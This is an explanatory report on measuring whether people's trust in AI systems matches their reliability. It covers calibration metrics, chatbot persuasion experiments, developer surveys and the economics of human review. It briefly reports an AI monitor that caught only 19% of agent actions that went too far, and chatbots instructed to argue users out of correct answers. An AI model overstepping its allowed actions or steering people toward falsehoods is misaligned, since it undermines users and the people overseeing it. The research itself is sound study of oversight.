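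Suppose the AI is right on 80 of the 100 answers. User A rates every answer at 80%. User B rates the correct answers at 95% and the wrong ones at 55%. User C rates 70 correct and 5 wrong answers at 90%, and the other 10 correct and 15 wrong answers at 50%. All three users check any answer they rate under 70%.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| Gap | 0 | +7 points | 0 |
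| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Answers checked | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Errors among them | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

User A has the best calibration but catches none of the wrong answers, while User B has the worst calibration but checks exactly the 20 wrong answers. User B's calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15, because she trusts correct answers 5 points too little and wrong ones 55 points too much. These errors partly offset each other, so the gap between her average trust and the AI's accuracy is only 7 points. For User C, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. She trusts the correct answer more in 1,050 pairs and both equally in 500. Counting each tie as half gives (1,050 + 250) ÷ 1,600, or 0.81.

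In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) draw the same distinction for language models' confidence in their own answers. In the studies they cite, discrimination on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a discrimination of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a discrimination of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. A person who could tell good answers from bad only that well would similarly have to check many correct answers to find most of the wrong ones.

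Calibration still matters because it determines whether a person sets her threshold in the right place. Checking an answer makes sense when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the burden of checking. If that burden is half the harm of an error, User B should check every answer she rates below 50%. She rates the wrong answers at 55%, so she would check none of them, despite her perfect discrimination.

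The calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. With all 100 answers in one group, it equals the size of the gap, and User B's falls from 0.15 to 0.07. Very small groups can make the error look too large. If a group contains ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being correct, the share that turn out correct will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, so a perfectly calibrated person would appear to have a calibration error of about 0.10 in that group. Studies with few answers per person should therefore use few groups or pool answers from several people, although pooling can hide the fact that some people trust too much and others too little.

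### Why 5 out of 7 is not a percentage

Most trust questionnaires don't provide the ratings needed to calculate the gap and the calibration error. Suppose the developer scores 5 out of 7 on a trust scale and her agent is right 80% of the time. Her score could be converted to 71% by dividing 5 by 7, or to 67% because the scale starts at 1 and 5 is two-thirds of the way from 1 to 7. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the agent is right, so comparing it with 80% can't show that she trusts the agent too little.

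Points on a trust scale don't correspond to fixed success rates. Two colleagues who both expect 80 correct answers out of 100 may choose 4 and 6, because one considers 80% poor and the other considers it impressive. The right score also depends on the stakes. An agent that is right 95% of the time might deserve a 6 for correcting button labels and a 2 for issuing refunds. The items often cover integrity and security too, which a success rate doesn't measure. Finally, an expected success rate is a belief, while Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Converting one into the other assumes that people with the same belief have the same attitude.

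Researchers can calculate the gap better by asking people, "How many of the agent's next 100 repairs will be correct?" They must say what counts as correct, such as passing the shop's tests and needing no further changes within a month. Chance still limits the comparison, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% will usually get between 72 and 88 of the next 100 repairs right. An estimate of 85 therefore isn't clear evidence of too much trust.

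That question gives only one number per person. To calculate calibration error and discrimination, the researcher has to ask "How likely is this repair to be correct?" about each repair, and some of the repairs must be wrong.

Ratings from 1 to 7 are enough to calculate discrimination, which depends only on the order of the ratings. If someone gives correct answers a 6 and wrong ones a 4, her discrimination is 1, whatever those numbers mean to her. Questionnaire scores can also show whether trust moves in the same direction as reliability, but not whether it has moved far enough.

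### Reliability is not one number either

The accuracy figure must come from the kind of work the person had in mind when she gave her trust rating. For example, Claude Code's AI monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but only 19% of the actions that went too far in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. A user who expected it to stop 80% of bad actions would have trusted it slightly too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

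Trust and reliability must be measured for the same unit, such as a single claim or a whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that one response may contain several claims and reasoning steps with different levels of uncertainty. If an answer makes five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the whole answer has a 77% chance of being free of errors. A reader who reports 95% confidence may be well calibrated about each claim but overestimate the reliability of the whole answer by 18 percentage points.

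Systems also differ in what they do when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

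The denominator excludes correct answers, so this rate isn't the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. The lowest rate was 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Astra still answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest.

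Guessing changes the reliability that a user experiences. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and neither gives partly correct answers. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40 questions, giving about 24 wrong answers, and the second guesses on 4% of them, giving about 2. About 72% of the first model's answers are then correct, compared with about 97% of the second's. A user who rates only the answers she receives should trust the second model much more, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

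Many tests don't show this difference. When it introduced its own test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring correct answers without penalising wrong ones rewards models for attempting every question. The firm adds that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new feature, where the developer can run the code to check whether it works.

Reliability also changes when the company replaces the model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. If a user switched to the newer model while her trust still reflected the older one, that trust would have been out of date. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November does not show a decline in reliability from GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October. Trust therefore has to be compared with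 figures from the same version of both the model and the test.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

The measures so far compare what people say with how often the AI is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead start from people's decisions and ask how much worse the results are than they could have been. Their measure of how much a person relies on the AI, the reliance level, is in effect the switch rate. They then compare four results:

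- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own first judgment.
- The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the details of the case, and chooses whichever source is likelier to do well.
- The constrained benchmark is the best result that this ideal decision-maker could achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
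- The actual result is what the real person achieved.

The distances between them separate two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The loan officer and the AI agreed on 60 of the 100 applications and were both right on 54 of them. On the other 40, the AI was right 30 times and she was right 10 times. Always following the AI gives 84 correct decisions and always following her own first judgment gives 64, so the baseline is 84. Choosing the right source every time gives 54 + 40 = 94, which is the benchmark.

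She followed the AI in 27 of the 40 disagreements, whereas the ideal was 30. If she had chosen the best 27 cases in which to follow it, she would have made 54 + 27 + 10 = 91 correct decisions. She actually made 79. Of the 15 correct decisions she missed compared with the ideal, 3 came from following the AI too rarely and 12 from following it in the wrong cases. Her reliance loss is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, and her discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. Her colleague, who followed the AI equally often but made 87 correct decisions, has the same reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 0.4.

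This resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. The officer did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she also abandoned six correct decisions after wrong advice, which researchers usually call relying too much. She would get five more decisions right by following the AI every time, but she can't get more than 84 right without learning to tell its good advice from its bad.

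Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so approving a bad loan can count for more than rejecting a good one. A difference from the ideal reliance level therefore counts as a loss only if it lowers the payoff. If the person and the AI were both guessing at random, every reliance level would do equally badly, so there would be no reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Explanations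 that help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong would therefore be more useful than a general warning to trust it less.

The other two experiments gave different results. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from adding human judgment. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI alone. In the other, people predicted rearrest, and those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the cases in which to rely on the AI.

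The benchmark is the least certain part of the calculation. The loan officer's 94 uses hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which source would be right in every case. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, choose the better source for each group and check the result on data they had set aside. Their conclusions held with both methods.

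The framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't fit someone who chooses a loan amount between her own figure and the AI's. It also doesn't show whether discrimination fails because a person misjudges the AI or because she misjudges herself. It is hardest to apply to coding agents, because a developer who asks for a fix usually has no version of her own to compare with the agent's.

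## Does reported trust follow the reliability of the system?

Trust follows the reliability of an AI system when people soon find out whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, they are about as likely to follow a system that is always wrong as one that is always right. They are better at telling a single system's correct answers from its wrong ones, though in one study they still accepted about half of the wrong ones. Trust can also move against reliability over time. Software developers reported less trust in AI in 2025 than in 2024, although the models had improved.

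### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

Researchers can compare systems of different quality by fixing the quality in advance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In the first study, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and the students got 49% right, about what guessing would produce. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

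The fifth question tested how this record had influenced the students. The chatbot now argued against each student's first answer, whether it was right or wrong, and its advice was right for about half of the students. At the end, the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The second experiment repeated this procedure with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers.

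| Chatbot's record | Followed on the fifth question, with feedback | Followed, without feedback | Rating, with feedback | Rating, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, students were just as likely to follow a chatbot that was always wrong as one that was right half of the time or always right. They did think that the chatbot that was always right had made fewer errors than the other two, but they could not tell those two apart. The differences in their willingness to follow the three chatbots were small enough to be due to chance.

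With feedback, the students rated the worst chatbot only 2.5, yet 61% of them had just followed it. Guessing explains part of this. The researchers had picked a fifth question on which each student was unsure, and they calculate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. But a student who had seen the chatbot fail four times out of four had good reason to keep the answer it argued against. The students also gave their ratings after learning the fifth answer, so they had slightly more evidence than when they decided whether to switch.

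Students' ratings of their willingness to follow advice also differed little between the two better chatbots, averaging 4.1 for one that had always been right and 3.9 for one that had been wrong half of the time. The students had clearly noticed the errors. Also on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often each chatbot was wrong at 3.0 and 4.6 on average. Their error estimates therefore tracked reliability more closely than their willingness to follow advice did.

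The first two experiments took place at different times, so the contrast between them might have come from differences between the students. The third experiment removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made it harder for the chatbot to persuade them. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

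These chatbots had been told to persuade people, unlike AI systems that make ordinary errors. Half of the students in the third experiment therefore saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Students followed the AI less often without the persuasion, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a source with a perfect record and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%, so removing the persuasion did not make students notice a bad record.

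The fourth experiment used the newer GPT-5. Its participants were paid adults, and everyone who made decisions received feedback. They followed the AI on the last question 90% of the time if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. When the adviser was another participant, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a person's record made little or no difference. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, people followed it in 83% of their disagreements with it. In these experiments, trust started high and fell when people saw errors, and a good record added little.

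### Right and wrong answers from one system

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these often indicate fairly well whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the model's probabilities with people's estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Their estimates also separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

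So a developer may trust a long, orderly account of a repair more because of its length. The three models in that study are now old, and newer ones may explain themselves differently. In the more recent fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed GPT-5 on the last question in 78% of cases when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. That gap of 15 percentage points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With human advisers the gap was 32 points, perhaps because they were worse than GPT-5 at defending false answers.

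In a 2026 experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues tested how people respond to ordinary errors by an AI that had not been instructed to persuade them. The 192 participants, none of whom had a medical occupation, decided whether to accept the AI's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One group, which saw no indication of how certain the model was, accepted 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, this group's average confidence was 4.2 in the right answers and 2.8 in the wrong ones.

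Reported trust therefore followed correctness from one answer to the next. Participants could search the web and open the AI's links, so some probably found the errors by checking. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and only four were wrong, so the result depends heavily on how obvious those mistakes were. As models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Developers' trust from 2023 to 2026

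The longest record of trust in AI at work comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers that surveys tens of thousands of developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports how many of them used AI tools up to 2025, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives the latest figure. Tech.co's *Survey* compares the share with a favourable view of AI from 2023 to 2025. The table uses The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* for trust in the accuracy of AI output, and Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), for distrust.

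| Year | Use AI tools | View AI favourably | Trust its accuracy | Distrust its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | Different question | Different question |

*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), also published by Stack Overflow, gives lower figures for the same fall, from 40% to 29%. In each account, trust fell by about ten points in a year.

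A change in the questionnaire does not explain the fall in trust. According to Stack Overflow's retrospective, the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer, which could have led fewer people to say they trusted AI. It should also have led fewer to say they distrusted it, but distrust rose by 15 points. The share of people who said neither fell from 26% to 21%.

In October 2026, Stack Overflow announced a dramatic recovery. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts the share with some level of trust at more than 87%, up from 31% the year before. But the survey had replaced the old answers with new ones:

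| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of all answers that begin with "trust", whatever condition follows. A developer who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks could reasonably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, but now counts as trusting it. The results from the two years can't be compared, so they don't show whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same.

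The question about favourable views is a better comparison, although it measures liking more than trust. Between 2025 and 2026, favourable views rose from 60% to 62% and unfavourable ones from 20% to about 22%. Opinion hardly moved, even though the tools changed a lot that year. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled in the last months of 2025.

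### Why trust fell as models improved

The fall in trust may reflect a change in who answered the survey, but a shift between countries is unlikely to explain a drop of ten points in a single year. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, trust ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India. Even if Germans had replaced Indians, they would have had to do so in about 29% of the whole sample to lower overall trust by ten points.

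New users could also have lowered the average if they were more sceptical than earlier users. Suppose that only users answered the question about trust, and that those who had used AI in 2024 still trusted it at the old rate of 43%. They would make up 62 of every 79 users in 2025. Even if no new users trusted AI, 34% of all users would still trust it, slightly more than the survey found. New users can therefore explain the whole fall only if almost none of them trusted AI. More likely, some earlier users lost trust, or trusting users stopped answering the survey.

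People who are satisfied with AI have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, so they may be less likely to answer its survey. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 64% of people visit less for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the sources of AI answers. The number of responses fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. If the people who stopped responding were mostly those who trusted AI, reported trust would fall even if no developer's opinion changed.

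Developers may also have given AI harder work. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a fifth of the tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 82%. A year later, a better model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but three-fifths of the tasks developers give it are hard. The overall success rate falls to 74%, so a developer who trusts the tool less has judged her experience correctly. The surveys can't confirm this, since Stack Overflow changed its questions about tasks between 2024 and 2025 and never asks how difficult the tasks are. In 2026, 67% of developers who used AI for development had it write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers use.

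Rising expectations would produce the same result even if the quality of the AI's work did not change. A developer who was pleased in 2023 when AI completed a line of code may be annoyed in 2025 when it gets a whole feature slightly wrong. This explanation is plausible, but no survey has tested it. Stack Overflow could test it by asking respondents to rate the same few pieces of AI-written code every year. Falling ratings would mean that expectations had risen.

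More direct evidence supports the fourth explanation, that people had seen more errors. In 2025, 66% of developers complained about AI code that was almost right but needed fixing. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people began with high trust and lost it when feedback exposed mistakes. A year of daily use gives a developer many more chances to find mistakes than a few tries.

Some people outside programming also say they trust AI less because of its errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 31% described a significant loss of trust, 20% a minor one and 49% no change. Some of the 31% apparently lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." No change can also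 be a reasonable response, because some participants had expected errors from the start.

The people with the most experience of AI like it most, which is a problem for this explanation. In the 2026 survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view, against 62% of all respondents. Stack Overflow presents this as opinion improving with use, but people who like a tool also use it more, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using it daily. To separate these effects, Stack Overflow would have to survey the same developers every year, including those who had given up on AI.

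More than one of these explanations may be true, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall in trust. Experience of errors has the best support, while newcomers and the mix of countries look too weak to explain the fall on their own. The fall doesn't prove that developers became worse judges of AI, because although models improved on fixed tests, nobody measured how reliable they were on the work these developers gave them.

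### Does more autonomy show that users have learned?

Behaviour has moved in the opposite direction from reported trust. Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval about twice as often as newer users. They may have learned how reliable the agent is and now give it as much freedom as its reliability justifies.

This kind of learning is possible because programming provides feedback. The developer finds out within minutes if the agent's repair fails the shop's tests, and the students who received feedback responded to a chatbot's record after only four results. But she may not find out for months that the repair opened a security hole. Her own sessions show her only how often the agent fails visibly, so she could come to trust it too much with work whose faults emerge late.

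The same rise could come from habit. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in the session, although they had learned nothing to suggest that those commands were safer. In the chatbot experiments, however, students who got no feedback generally followed the chatbot about as often in later conversations as in the first. Five conversations is a short time to form a habit, though.

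Selection could produce the rise even if no user changed their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 switch off approvals on the first day while 800 never do. All 200 continue to their 750th session, but only 300 of the 800 do. The rest stop because the prompts annoy them or they have less work for the agent. The share working without approvals is then 20% among beginners and 40% (200 of 500) among those who reach their 750th session.

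Willingness to delegate also depends on more than how good someone thinks an AI is. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose among three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. They rejected all three 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult. Changing the role of the same advisers to acting on the person's behalf raised this to 38%.

Anthropic could distinguish between most of these explanations using records it has or could collect. To measure selection, it would follow each user from the first session and compare the early habits of users who stayed with those of users who left. If experienced users used auto-approval as often in their first 50 sessions as they do now, their habits did not change with experience.

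For users who did change, the timing and pattern of the change would distinguish learning from habit. If a user has learned, she should give the agent more freedom on the kinds of tasks where it has succeeded for her, and take some back after a failure or when a new model turns out to be worse. If she is acting from habit, her approvals should increase with the number of prompts she has answered, regardless of the task or the results. This evidence would still have gaps, because users who suspect the agent is worse may also have harder tasks.

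Anthropic could learn more from an experiment that randomly gives some new users a regular report of which of the agent's changes later needed repair, and gives others no report. If the first group's use of auto-approval then followed the agent's record more closely, the reports would be the cause. Anthropic could also ask users to estimate how many of the agent's next 100 changes will need repair. If users are learning how reliable the agent is, and not just getting used to it, their estimates should be more accurate after 750 sessions than after 50.

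### What improves calibration, and by how much

Feedback has the largest measured effect. In the first two chatbot experiments, people followed the good chatbot 1 percentage point more often than the bad one without feedback, and 34 points more often with it. In the third, they followed the good chatbot 10 points less often than the bad one without feedback, and 46 points more often with it.

However, students who had seen the chatbot prove right four times were more likely to believe it when it was wrong. Of these students, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of students who had not seen its earlier answers confirmed. Feedback improved students' calibration by teaching them how good the chatbot was on average, but it did not improve their discrimination, which is their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

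The experiments also compared an assistant that is always right with one that is always wrong. Four results are enough to tell those two apart, but real systems differ much less. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get four questions out of four right in 41% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time will do so in 66%. Someone would need to see about 200 results from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. One developer rarely keeps count of so many, so an employer that pools the results of all its developers could give her a much better idea of the agent's reliability than her memory can.

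Showing people how uncertain the model is has had mixed results. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations written in a more or less certain tone, then looked at cases where the tone matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates came closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this second improvement was very strong in two of three experiments and moderate in the third. In most cases, people's estimates still had a larger calibration error than the model's probabilities.

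Villavicencio and colleagues showed the model's uncertainty with numbers and colours instead of tone. They compared four groups of 48 people. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw words highlighted in red, with darker red for words the model was less certain about.

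| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved people's decisions. Highlighting words raised their agreement with the AI from 67% of all answers to 73%, and they also agreed more often with wrong answers. People may have taken a page with few dark words as a sign that the answer was sound. The researchers deliberately left the model's confidence scores unadjusted, and models often give high scores to wrong answers. A display can only help people find errors if the model's scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

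The display of reasoning steps had the clearest effect on checking. People who saw it opened the AI's links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. With this display, people searched for about a third of the wrong answers and only about 15% of the right ones. Without any display, they searched about equally often for both. The display therefore mostly reduced searches that would have found no error, but people who saw it still accepted as many wrong answers as those who saw no display.

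A trust questionnaire would not have shown the changes in agreement and checking. Average confidence in the AI's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in every group, with no detectable difference.

Knowledge of the subject also helps, though the evidence is less direct. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from their experiments, leaving out those in which the chatbot's record could have influenced people. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was correct. The chatbot talked an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident out of their correct answer, compared with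 60% of those who were 90% confident.

Confidence is only a rough sign of knowledge, and even confident people who were right usually deferred to the AI. The experienced radiologists' greater resistance to wrong suggestions also suggests that knowledge helps, but neither finding isolates its effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to teach a subject to randomly chosen participants and then compare how well they and the others judge an AI's answers about it.

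## How much human review is enough?

Reviewing a decision is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. For a single item, the condition is

*p*·*h*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*

The left side is the chance that the item is faulty (*p*), times the detection rate (*h*), times the loss that catching the fault would prevent (*L*). The right side is the cost of the review (*c*) plus the expected cost of false alarms, which is the chance that the item is sound, times the false alarm rate (*f*), times the cost of rejecting a sound item (*F*).

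### A rule for one decision

Suppose the developer's agent proposes a change to the payment system. The chance of a fault is 1%, she would catch half of these faults, and a missed fault would cost the shop $10,000. Ignoring false alarms, her review is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50, far more than the $5 cost of five minutes of her time at $60 an hour. If she also rejects 2% of sound changes and each wrong rejection costs $200, false alarms add only about $4 to the cost of the review.

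Reviewing a routine command is worth only about four seconds of the reviewer's time. If 0.1% of these commands are faulty, each fault causes a $500 loss, and reviewers catch 13.6% of faults (the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands), a review saves 7 cents on average.

An AI monitor reduces this value further because it removes many faults and leaves some that people also tend to miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 5% of those it let through. At these rates, reviewing a routine command that the monitor has passed is worth about 0.3 cents. The four-second review would be worth its cost only if a fault did about $12,000 of damage. This fits Anthropic's policy of dropping most prompts while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. However, a developer working on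 her own system may catch more than the testers did.

The rule also gives a break-even fault rate. Without false alarms, review is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*h*·*L*). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version, *c* ÷ *L*, which assumes that review always prevents the loss. If the reviewer catches only half of the faults, the break-even rate is twice that.

When some mistakes are worse than others, each kind needs its own threshold for review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. It uses illustrative costs of 1 unit for an expert review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day. If the expert is always right, a prediction that the river is safe should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds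 1%. A prediction of danger should go to review only when that chance exceeds 33%. By the same logic, the developer should need much less doubt to check an agent's claim that a deletion is harmless than to check its warning that a deletion is risky.

Checking part of a draft can save more time than checking all of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers, which are easier to study under controlled conditions than people. Looking up one line of a draft took 3 minutes, a full check took nine lookups (27 minutes), and a missed error took up 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check therefore saves time on average when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so it saves time once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup saves a net average of 6.6 minutes per draft, while a full check saves 3. Each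 of these detection rates comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

A company needs its own figures to use the rule. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, suggests recording how often reviewers correct a machine's error, accept an error, change a correct output, or pass an unclear case to someone else. These counts give the detection and false alarm rates, as long as someone later establishes which outputs were wrong.

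The rule can also undervalue review when one error leads to others. Darapaneni and colleagues model an agent whose unreviewed mistakes spread into its later actions. If mistakes didn't spread, an action whose expected harm was less than the cost of review would never be worth reviewing. When they do spread, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of actions in their example even if the expected harm is only a third of the review cost, and 92% if it is four-fifths. These percentages depend on how fast errors spread, which the paper assumes rather than measures. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

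### The limit on attention

A reviewer who spends five minutes on one draft also delays everything else in her queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model of teams that check AI drafts. As the queue grows, each minute of review delays more drafts. In the model, the team then does best by letting more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and spending less time on the risky ones too. Even diligent reviewers could therefore become less thorough just when the AI is producing the most work.

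More review can catch fewer faults in total only if the extra volume makes people less careful with items they would have reviewed anyway. In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate fell as the session went on. If the decline affects only later prompts, each extra prompt still adds a small chance of catching a fault, so the total keeps rising.

Suppose a reviewer has one hour, and 2% of changes are faulty. If she spends a minute on each of 60 changes and catches 60% of the faults, she finds 0.72 faults on average. If she spends 15 seconds on each of 240 changes and catches 10% of the faults, she finds 0.48 on average, a third fewer, even though she reviews four times as many changes.

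That result holds only for tasks where a quick look is almost useless. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewers' first lookup was the most productive, so nine lookups spread over nine faulty drafts would catch about three errors, while nine on one draft would catch one. A quick look may also work for a command that deletes a whole database, since the danger is visible at a glance, but not for a subtle change to tax rules, because the developer has to understand the code before she can notice anything wrong.

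### Letting a score choose what people see

When people can't review everything, a company can use a score, often the model's confidence in its answer, to decide which cases to route to them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, when the number of reviews is fixed and all errors are equally harmful, people should review the yes-or-no cases that the model rates closest to 50%. When some errors are more harmful than others, Yu and colleagues rank cases by how much harm a review is expected to prevent, so each additional review is expected to prevent no more harm than the one before it.

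Routing cases to human reviewers improves accuracy only if the reviewers do better than the model on those cases. In the salmon study, the model was right on about 93% of the cases it sent for review, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse. *READY or Not* (2026), which examines AI agents in businesses, likewise finds that the reliability a company could reach depended more on the assumed success rate of human review than on the agents' ability.

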